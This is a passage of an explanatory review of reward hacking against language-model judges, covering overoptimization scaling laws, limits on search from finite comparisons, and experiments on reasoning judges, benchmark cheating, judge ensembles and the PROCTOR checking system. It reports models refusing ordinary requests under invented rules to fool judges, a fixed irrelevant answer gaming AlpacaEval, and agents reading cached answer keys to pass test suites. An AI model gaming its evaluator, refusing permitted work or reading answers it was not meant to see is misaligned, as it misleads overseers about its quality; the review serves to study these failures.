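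In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Gold ratings came from a frozen 32-billion-parameter judge. Larger training judges generally led to higher gold ratings, even when the judge was bigger than the model it was training. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter writer's gold rating peaked after about 130 steps and the 4-billion-parameter writer's after about 320, while the two smaller writers peaked near the end of the run at 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, the largest writer was still near its best at the end.

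The larger writer models may have exploited the reasoning judges' weaknesses sooner, but this result is only loosely comparable with Gao and colleagues' because Raychev and colleagues measured time in training steps rather than KL divergence and used a different training method and kind of judge. Their gold judge was also trained on Reddit votes on human stories and could rate very repetitive work highly. In one of the configurations they inspected, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line.

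Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the trained model close to the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score. Its effect on quality was similar to stopping training earlier, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues found that the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating, at a divergence of about 0.9 nats. That fits the rising part of the curve, where a stronger penalty only limits improvement, so it gives little indication of where their curve would start to fall.

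### How far the curve generalises

Similar curves appear in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same degradation under direct preference optimization, even though that method has no separate reward model. The degradation can begin before training has completed one pass through the data. Khalaf and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell in best-of-*n* selection with proxies of only 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons.

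*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rises and then falls as *n* grows. Each problem has a known answer that a program can check without another judge, so this decline is not an artefact of using a model as the gold standard.

The exact laws are less certain than the general shape. Gao and colleagues used one family of models and one type of task, and their gold model leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. They also expected the laws to break down if models could deliberately manipulate a judge, which they thought their own models could not do. The agents that resubmitted unchanged methods to Anthropic's leaderboard in the hope of a lucky score were already reasoning about their scorer, so a curve fitted to 2022 models is a weak guide to such a search.

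### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of training comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose an answer in their paper of September 2026. They consider a large collection of possible responses whose gold scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Any given response is relevant to a prompt with probability *p*. If a judge learns from *M* comparisons and the search has a KL budget of *K*, the average gain over the starting model is at most

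σ · √(2 · min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Searching harder raises *K*, and collecting more data raises the logarithm.

The proof handles search and data separately:

- **Search:** The starting model picks responses without knowing their gold scores, so its average gain is zero. Raising the average means shifting probability towards better responses. For a normal distribution, raising the mean by *g* standard deviations takes a divergence of at least *g*²/2. A budget of *K* therefore buys at most √(2*K*) standard deviations.
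- **Data:** *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, since each has two. The judge has learned nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact gold score of every response they covered, the search could do no better than take the best relevant one. There are about 2*pM* of these, and the highest of *N* independent normal values is on average no more than √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 inside the logarithm covers cases where no compared response is relevant.

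The researchers also constructed a case that nearly reaches the bound. They chose about √(2*M*) responses and compared every pair, which yields a complete ranking if the labels contain no noise. Picking the highest-ranked relevant response then comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when both the data and the KL budget are large.

At *p* = 1 and with no tight limit on search, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most √(2 · log 1,201), or 3.77 standard deviations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is √(2 · log 600,001), or 5.16, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%. By the best-of-*n* formula, the amount of search is the tighter limit up to about 3,300 candidates in the smaller case and 1.6 million in the larger one. Beyond that, the number of comparisons is the tighter limit.

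Beyond that point the ceiling stays flat. The constructed judge scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, so it already allows for luck, and a harder search against it would at worst bring no improvement. Real judges allow for luck less well, particularly with unusual responses. The theorem therefore explains why improvement is limited, but explaining the decline in Gao and colleagues' curves requires the errors described earlier.

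### Testing the limit

To test the prediction about data, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 and had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold gain at any *n*, and then checked which function of *M* best described how this peak grew. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the share of variation explained (*R*²) was:

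| Function of *M* | *R*² |
|---|---|
| √(log *M*) | 0.992 |
| log *M* | 0.990 |
| √*M* | 0.803 |
| *M* | 0.571 |

Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, *R*² for √(log *M*) ranged from 0.947 to 0.992, with the lowest values coming from noisy labels. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M* over this range, but distinguish less clearly between √(log *M*) and log *M*. When labels were noiseless, √(log *M*) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fitted slightly better when labels were noisy.

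If the √(log *M*) curve continued, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about 9% of the gain from increasing it from 600 to 300,000. Achieving that gain again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. This is far outside the tested range, so the figure is an illustration of how flat the curve is, not a forecast.

Aouad and colleagues fitted the curve's starting level and slope freely, so their good fit supports slow growth but not the bound's actual values. Choosing among 8,192 answers uses about 8.0 nats. At *p* = 1, data is then the tighter limit in the formula only below roughly 1,500 comparisons, yet the observed peak kept growing with data far beyond that number. The formula at *p* = 1 therefore allows larger gains than a real judge achieves. Either the effective *p* is well below 1, or real judges learn much less from each comparison than the theory allows.

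The theory's strongest assumption is that the gold scores of different responses are independent, so learning that one response is good provides no information about a similar one. But a reward model is useful because it can generalise. A judge that correctly learned to prefer accurate refund dates could score millions of answers that no annotator had compared, so the formula isn't a hard limit for such a judge. The parameter *p* allows the same comparisons to help with different prompts, but only when the same response is relevant to both.

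The theory's other assumptions are milder. It assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but the slow growth appeared even though the scores were skewed for the four prompts the researchers examined. It also assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover developers who collect new labels on the search's outputs. The researchers say that human preferences and the training of a model's weights still need to be tested.

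### What this means for a search budget

A judge trained on a finite set of comparisons can support only a limited amount of useful search. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows like log(*pM*). For best-of-*n*, the number of candidates should therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a developer with ten times the data could justify trying about ten times as many candidates. The extra gain would still be small, because the gain grows only with the square root of that logarithm.

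Freezing a judge after training also fixes *M*. The search can continue for as long as someone pays for computing power, but the information behind the judge's scores doesn't increase. If the customer-service company runs its instruction search for a month instead of a night, the scores are still based on the same comparisons.

That company cannot use either scaling law to decide when to stop. Both laws come from searches over answers to individual prompts, and an evolutionary search over instructions has no simple formula for its KL divergence. A prompted language-model judge may also not have been trained on comparisons, which would leave *M* undefined. The company would have to find the peak by having customers rate the winners at several stages of the search, or by scoring them against another trusted standard.

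## Whether stronger judges or different judges stop the exploitation

When a search exploits its judge, the developer can switch to a stronger judge or have a different one re-score the winners. The customer-service company might switch to a judge that reasons before grading, then have another model check whether the winning instruction is really better. Both remedies help in some experiments. But in a careful test at Meta and Yale, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a small model that ended up fooling much larger judges it had never trained against.

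### Judges that reason before they grade

The experiment follows Gao and colleagues' design, in which a large model takes the place of human judges. This model, called the gold judge, was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The researchers used about 164,000 examples graded by the gold judge to train other judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters.

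The non-reasoning judges learned to output a grade directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and grades, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's. The finished judges supplied the rewards for training three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. In this stage, the gold judge only graded the models' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, to measure whether they were improving.

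Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum grade of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak in gold score, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. Adding a KL penalty to training with that judge didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

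With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, it still declined, though less severely. From the scores alone, reasoning appeared to have solved the problem for the larger judges.

The researchers then read about 100 outputs from the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model consistently refused ordinary requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b already included a warning against such text. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

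The deception also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The judge here was GPT-4.1. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's correction for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
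| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The pointwise row shows the model that refused requests. The model trained with a pairwise judge used a related form of deception and nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on both parts. Without the style correction, it beat the opponent 99.2% of the time in creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts. The last row shows a far larger model from the same family, as a rough guide to what honest answers might have scored.

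The models trained from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did less well, and the researchers attribute this to the difference in starting model. Whether a search finds an exploit therefore depends on what proposes the candidates as well as on the judge. Both deceived judges date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Agreement on ordinary answers

Each judge's alpha, its agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, did not predict these outcomes:

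| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| Qwen3-8B, learned to reason without imitation | 0.86 | Fell |
| Qwen3-4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with almost identical agreement had opposite results. The judges that succeeded were the ones that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to this reasoning was essential.

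The judge trained to imitate the gold judge may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards. If so, a search against the imitator would tend to find outputs that the gold judge also overrates, whereas a search against a non-reasoning judge would find outputs that only that judge overrates. The gold score would then rise in the first case and fall in the second, even though both searches had exploited their judges. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

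*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a similar case in which a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, but training with it produced better models.

### An answer that ignores the question

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provided strong evidence that an advanced judge could prefer worthless text. The researchers submitted one fixed answer, unrelated to any of the instructions, for every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% against GPT-4 Turbo, and random search raised this to 86.5%. The best verified score of any real model at the time was 57.5%.

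Before random search, the fixed answer's win rate was 59.5%, and correcting for length added 17 points because the answer was short. The optimised answer also won 83.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The search didn't require access to any benchmark's questions. But with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, fixed answers that merely claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of the time.

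Zheng and colleagues also tried two Llama 3 models as judges. The version of the exploit made without random search won only 2.9% of comparisons when the 8-billion-parameter model judged and 0.4% when the 70-billion-parameter model did. A new random search against each judge raised the win rates to 95.4% and 95.1%.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the original answer had little effect on the Llama judges because those models were worse at following instructions than GPT-4. If so, a more capable judge can be more vulnerable to some exploits.

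Newer benchmarks have not clearly stopped the exploitation. Arena-Hard-V2 uses a newer judge than the benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues attacked, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' models still fooled it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested judges under deliberate attack and found that they were still vulnerable, as was a commercial evaluation platform from Alibaba.

Newer judges seem better at rejecting simple tricks. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a judge grading short answers rejected over 90% of the fixed replies submitted in place of students' answers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B accepted the empty opener "Thought process:" on 1.5% of 471 problems. In tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, the same opener fooled some older open models 60% to 90% of the time, although those tests used different problems.

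These tests used fixed lists of replies and did not search for new ones. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* did not train a model against Qwen3.8-27B, because the judge would have rewarded the known tricks at most about once every six training steps.

### When a second judge is an independent check

Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 2% of bad answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second judge will reject 98% of the exploits that a search finds against the first, but it will reject none if both make the same mistakes. A developer can't distinguish these cases by testing each judge separately, because each judge accepts 2% of bad answers in both.

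GPT-4.1 shared the weakness that the search had found, although it differed from the judges used to train Liu, Yu and colleagues' models in most respects a developer might think important. It was a different and much larger model, with a different prompt and different test questions. The format was also new for the pointwise model, because GPT-4.1 compared answers in pairs. However, OpenAI built both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and similar training may have given them similar faults. Arena-Hard-V2 also supports Gemini 2.5 as a judge, but the researchers used only GPT-4.1 because it gives more stable results.

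Exploits carried over less completely in a smaller experiment with judges from three families. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The judge saw each problem and the model's solution, but no reference answer, and had to say whether the solution was correct. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions before training. The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which started with 33% of held-out problems right, were:

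| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Held-out problems right at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
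| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Within each family, the larger judge ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, a higher AUC (the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one) generally went with less exploitation, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a useful guide here, unlike in the Meta and Yale experiment, but only a rough one. Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B had nearly the same AUC, but the share of wrong answers they ended up accepting ranged from 76% to 89%.

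No judge raised the average held-out accuracy of either model by more than 4 points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 points, so it had room to improve. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, though the sharp declines under the weakest judges probably can.

Most exploits looked like ordinary solutions but contained a mistake that their format and wording would not reveal. In one that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

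Wang tested whether the exploits transfer by having Llama-3.2-3B judge wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. On the scale used, 0 means that the judge is fooled no more often than before training, and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer. Exploits found against the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two models, so Llama caught them about as well as usual or better. Exploits found against the two larger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, so they transferred in part. The scoring program had misread some correct answers as wrong, which may inflate the upper end of that range.

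A second judge from another family would therefore have caught many of these exploits, but it would have missed more when the first judge was better. The study covers one task and judges of at most 8 billion parameters that gave a verdict without reasoning. It ran each combination only two to four times.

### Prompts tuned for a lenient or a strict judge

Transfer is harder to interpret when nobody has a reliable measure of quality. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for answering Swiss law exam questions, using a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a stricter one, DeepSeek-V3. In each of six rounds, a model rewrote the prompt using the answers that had scored below the original prompt's, and the program kept the version that did best on 240 validation questions.

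The researchers did this separately for each judge and for four models that answered the questions. They then had both judges score both tuned prompts on 2,541 new questions, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model answering | Strict judge: original prompt | Strict judge: tuned for strict | Strict judge: tuned for lenient | Lenient judge: original prompt | Lenient judge: tuned for strict | Lenient judge: tuned for lenient |
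|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

Every tuned prompt also raised the score from the judge it was not tuned for. Prompts tuned for the lenient judge gained 3.5 to 12.1 points with the strict judge, while prompts tuned for the strict judge gained 1.0 to 5.8 points with the lenient one. For three of the four models, the strict judge scored the prompt tuned for the lenient judge higher than the one tuned for the strict judge, though for Qwen3-32B the difference is small enough to be chance.

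Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback. The strict judge's criticism led to narrow prohibitions, some tied to particular statutes, while the lenient judge's led to general frameworks for legal analysis. They recommend tuning prompts with a lenient judge. Two judges and one tuning run per combination are weak evidence for that recommendation, especially as the judges also differ in size, developer and training, and one comes from the same family as two of the models being judged.

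The gains could reflect better legal answers, features that both judges wrongly reward, or some of each. The researchers read the ten answers with the largest gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible than weak originals, so at least part of the improvement looks real. But these ten are not a representative sample, and all of them were longer than the originals. If both judges prefer longer answers, that would also explain why the gains carried over from one judge to the other. Blind grading by lawyers would help separate the two explanations.

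Tuning against several judges at once achieved very little. Elganayni and colleagues tuned a prompt for Qwen3-32B using the lowest score from a group of three judges. The tuned prompt gained 0.8 points with the group and 1.0 with the lenient judge, but lost 0.8 with the strict one. The researchers think the judges' conflicting feedback hindered the search. Combining judges may make an objective harder to exploit, but here it also made improvement harder.

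The choice of judge also affects reinforcement learning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, changed only the judge, and found meaningful differences between the trained models.

### What a stronger judge improved

The best evidence in favour of stronger judges comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. The judge marked each criterion in a question-specific rubric as met or not met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which had also been the gold judge at Meta and Yale.

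A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results without influencing the training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected, giving important criteria more weight. They call this the exploitation rate:

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
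| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score of the medical model | Peaked at 0.293, then fell | Still rising at 0.316 |
| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of its run. The stronger judge helped substantially, although the researchers trained only one model per combination in the main comparison.

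The strong judge made the same types of mistake as the weaker one, in nearly the same proportions. Both credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or covered roughly the right topic. If most judges make these mistakes, a second judge may well repeat them. Judges also vary widely in accuracy on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* cites 18 judges whose balanced accuracy on the harder half of disputed rubric items ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

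The rubric probably helped gpt-oss-120b resist exploitation here, even though a small Llama model had exploited it so thoroughly before, because a refusal can't easily pass a criterion that requires the answer to name a particular drug. The choice of trained model may also have mattered, since Mahmoud and colleagues used a Qwen2.5 model, and Liu, Yu and colleagues' Qwen2.5 model had been less successful at exploitation than their Llama model. Training time may have mattered too, since the sudden rise in the Meta and Yale experiment came only after 700 to 1,000 steps, but differences in batch size and other settings make the step counts hard to compare.

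The last two rows of the table give the change in overall quality, on a scale of 1 to 7, when judges compared the trained model with the original without seeing the rubric. Quality fell in all four runs, though it fell less with the stronger judge. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

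The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. If the customer-service company's rubric gave most of its points for mentioning deadlines, addresses and documents, a search could raise the score by listing all of them in every reply, even if some were wrong. A better judge would apply that rubric more accurately, but someone would still have to rewrite it to stop the search from exploiting it.

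## Checks placed around a judge, and whether they leave it frozen

A developer who expects a judge to make mistakes can limit what its verdict decides. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) draws on several months of running prompt-rewriting searches in production, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents. It lists eleven ways the scores went wrong and describes PROCTOR, a system of checks meant to contain these errors.

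### How PROCTOR works

PROCTOR improves an agent's prompt by repeating six steps:

1. A controller, the only component that can run tests or change files, tests the current prompt on a set of training cases.
2. A language model called the Critic diagnoses the failures. It may not propose new wording.
3. A second model, the Optimizer, drafts a small edit based on the diagnosis.
4. Ordinary code checks the edit against fixed rules.
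5. A third model, the Teacher, reviews the edit. It considers, for example, whether a new rule would hold beyond the cases that prompted it.
6. The controller applies the edit and tests the prompt again. It keeps the edit unless the pass rate has fallen.

The Teacher cannot approve an edit that the code in step 4 has rejected. None of the three models has tools, so they cannot look up answers or apply their own edits. The Optimizer gets up to three attempts at an edit, and the Teacher's objections carry over from each attempt to the next. Wahi acknowledges that an edit accepted on the third attempt may only be better at getting the Teacher's approval.

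A learned judge produces much of the score in the second test, although Wahi calls the checks deterministic and treats that test as the one that measures reality. In the two contract suites (sets of test cases), a case passes when a language-model judge agrees that the output meets a written requirement. In the seven compliance suites, a judge decides whether the agent's reasoning matches a human reviewer's.

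### Bad changes that won

The oddest failure came from a simpler loop that Wahi used to tune a judge of code quality. An optimizer rewrote the judge's prompt, and the loop kept whichever version produced ratings closest to the reference ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without ratings, and the parser filled in a 3 for every quality. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, while the reference ratings lay closer to 3 on average, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the empty rubric.

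In another case, a judge that compared explanations favoured certain keywords. The optimizer exploited this by making the agent begin every explanation with boilerplate full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

A third failure began with the labels. A program that converted reviewers' feedback into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular phrase was missing from the record, even if the reviewer had called the clause a violation. It therefore labeled one agreement "compliant" even though the agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge marked the report as a false alarm, as even a perfect judge would have done with that label, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

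Some agents also had access to files and found the expected answers in cached results. On a suite of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the tools for reading them. The same thing happened in five other suites, where scores without access to the answers ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

### Five attempts to repair the judge

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge by changing its prompt. The table shows how often its rating exactly matched the reference rating for 54 code directories:

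| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (baseline) | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in backend code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in frontend code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
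| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output worked. The reported gain of 9.3 points compares round 6 with round 5, the worst of the six rounds. The gain over the baseline is 5.6 points, or three directories, from a single run of each version. The fall in mean error from 0.67 to 0.57 is somewhat better evidence, but it comes from the same runs.

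The reference ratings are a further weakness. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match the engineers rated the other 39, so most of the table measures how well one model agrees with another. Wahi discloses this and admits that the rest of the paper argues against such an arrangement. A judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of their ratings but only 51.9% across all 54, which implies about 41% on the rest. The drop could come from overfitting, the model-made ratings, or both.

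### What PROCTOR's checks caught

The code in step 4 rejects an edit that adds more than one example or changes more than two instructions (five when the Critic calls for a restructuring). It also rejects an edit that tells the agent to read files, search or run commands, breaks the prompt's format, or changes the output the prompt asks for. Wahi estimates that the three models used about 15,000 tokens in one run, compared with 45 million for testing, so rules like these use almost no compute by comparison.

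PROCTOR also sets aside a frozen holdout, a group of test cases that it picks once at the start and never shows to the three models. After each iteration, the controller reads only the overall pass rate on these cases.

For the last safeguard, Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite and treats a perfect score as a sign of cheating. The idea came from a contract case whose faulty answer key required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would produce that answer, so the agents that passed it had evidently read the key.

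Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals:

| Reason | Count | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate fell | 6 | The Teacher had approved all six edits, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3% |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 | The code rejected these before the Teacher saw them |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 | The Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples, but the code allowed one |
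| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 | Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught this |
| An agent passed an impossible case | 1 | The agent had read cached answers |

Wahi overstates the result by describing each of these as "a corrupted or regressed promotion that did not happen", since the loop did promote the empty rubric, and the two edits with extra examples had followed the Optimizer's instructions. The six reversals are more convincing because testing those edits caught harm that reading them had missed. But without a comparison run that lacked the checks, the count can't be used to tell how much the checks improved the final prompts.

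The holdout was a weaker check than the design suggests. PROCTOR skips it for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which excludes seven of the ten. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain is only two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could change the result by one case. Wahi nevertheless regards the similar gains as good evidence that the improvement generalised.

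A holdout also can't expose keyword stuffing if the same judge marks the held-out cases, because the keywords will raise the held-out score too. The fixed rules don't check for this exploit, so the Teacher would have to notice it. The report has one author, covers one family of models and describes a system that outsiders can't inspect. It is valuable as a record of real failures, but it provides limited evidence that the remedies work.

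### Stopping before an exploit takes hold

A search can keep its judge and simply end sooner, either at a chosen step or once it has used up a KL budget of the kind derived earlier. The difficulty is knowing where to stop. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tests a way of predicting when a model will start to exploit its judge. The researchers listed 14 known tricks, such as answering with only "{" or "Thought process:". Before training, they measured how often the model produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded uses per step is

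exposure = 256 · P(model produces the trick) · P(judge accepts it)

If 1% of answers use a trick and the judge accepts 80% of them, the exposure is about 2. The model exploited at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Picking the trick by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been right in only six of the 12. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began. The researchers then forecast ten further runs and named the right trick in nine, and in all nine exploitation started within the forecast window.

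A developer could use such a forecast to decide when to stop, but only for tricks already on the list. The researchers also had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data, because a model without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. In their main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only answer in its group to earn a reward.

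In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe a method that monitors another warning sign, a sharp drop in the size of the trained model's final-layer activations. They also point out that reducing search pressure does not repair an unreliable reward. The next search against the same judge will have the same weakness to exploit. A stopping rule based on a falling gold score can also fail. In the Meta and Yale experiment, the gold score kept rising because the exploit also worked on the gold judge.

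### Averaging several judges

Averaging helps to the extent that judges make different mistakes. If *n* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of zero, ten judges count as ten. With a correlation of 1, they count as one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations by having judges choose the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

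| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six frontier models and five open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three frontier judges in the second row come from different companies and averaged 92% accuracy, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This weakens the case for treating unanimous agreement among leading models as a gold standard.

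A majority vote of Kohli's nine judges was right on 72.0% of the main set of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. If the correlation ρ between judges stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the more varied panel of eleven reached 91.5%. A developer who replaced strong judges with weak ones for variety could easily make the objective worse.

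Neither study ran a search against its panel. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had panels choose the best of up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. Averaging five judges' scores, instead of using a single judge, made the winner's score much less inflated but raised the share of correct winners by only 2.8 percentage points. With 32 candidates, the five-judge average chose a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although at least one candidate was correct on about 37%. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average at picking correct answers.

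Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose three judges each give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 6, with each judge adding 2 points for its confident tone. The judges give the same scores and agree completely in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel.

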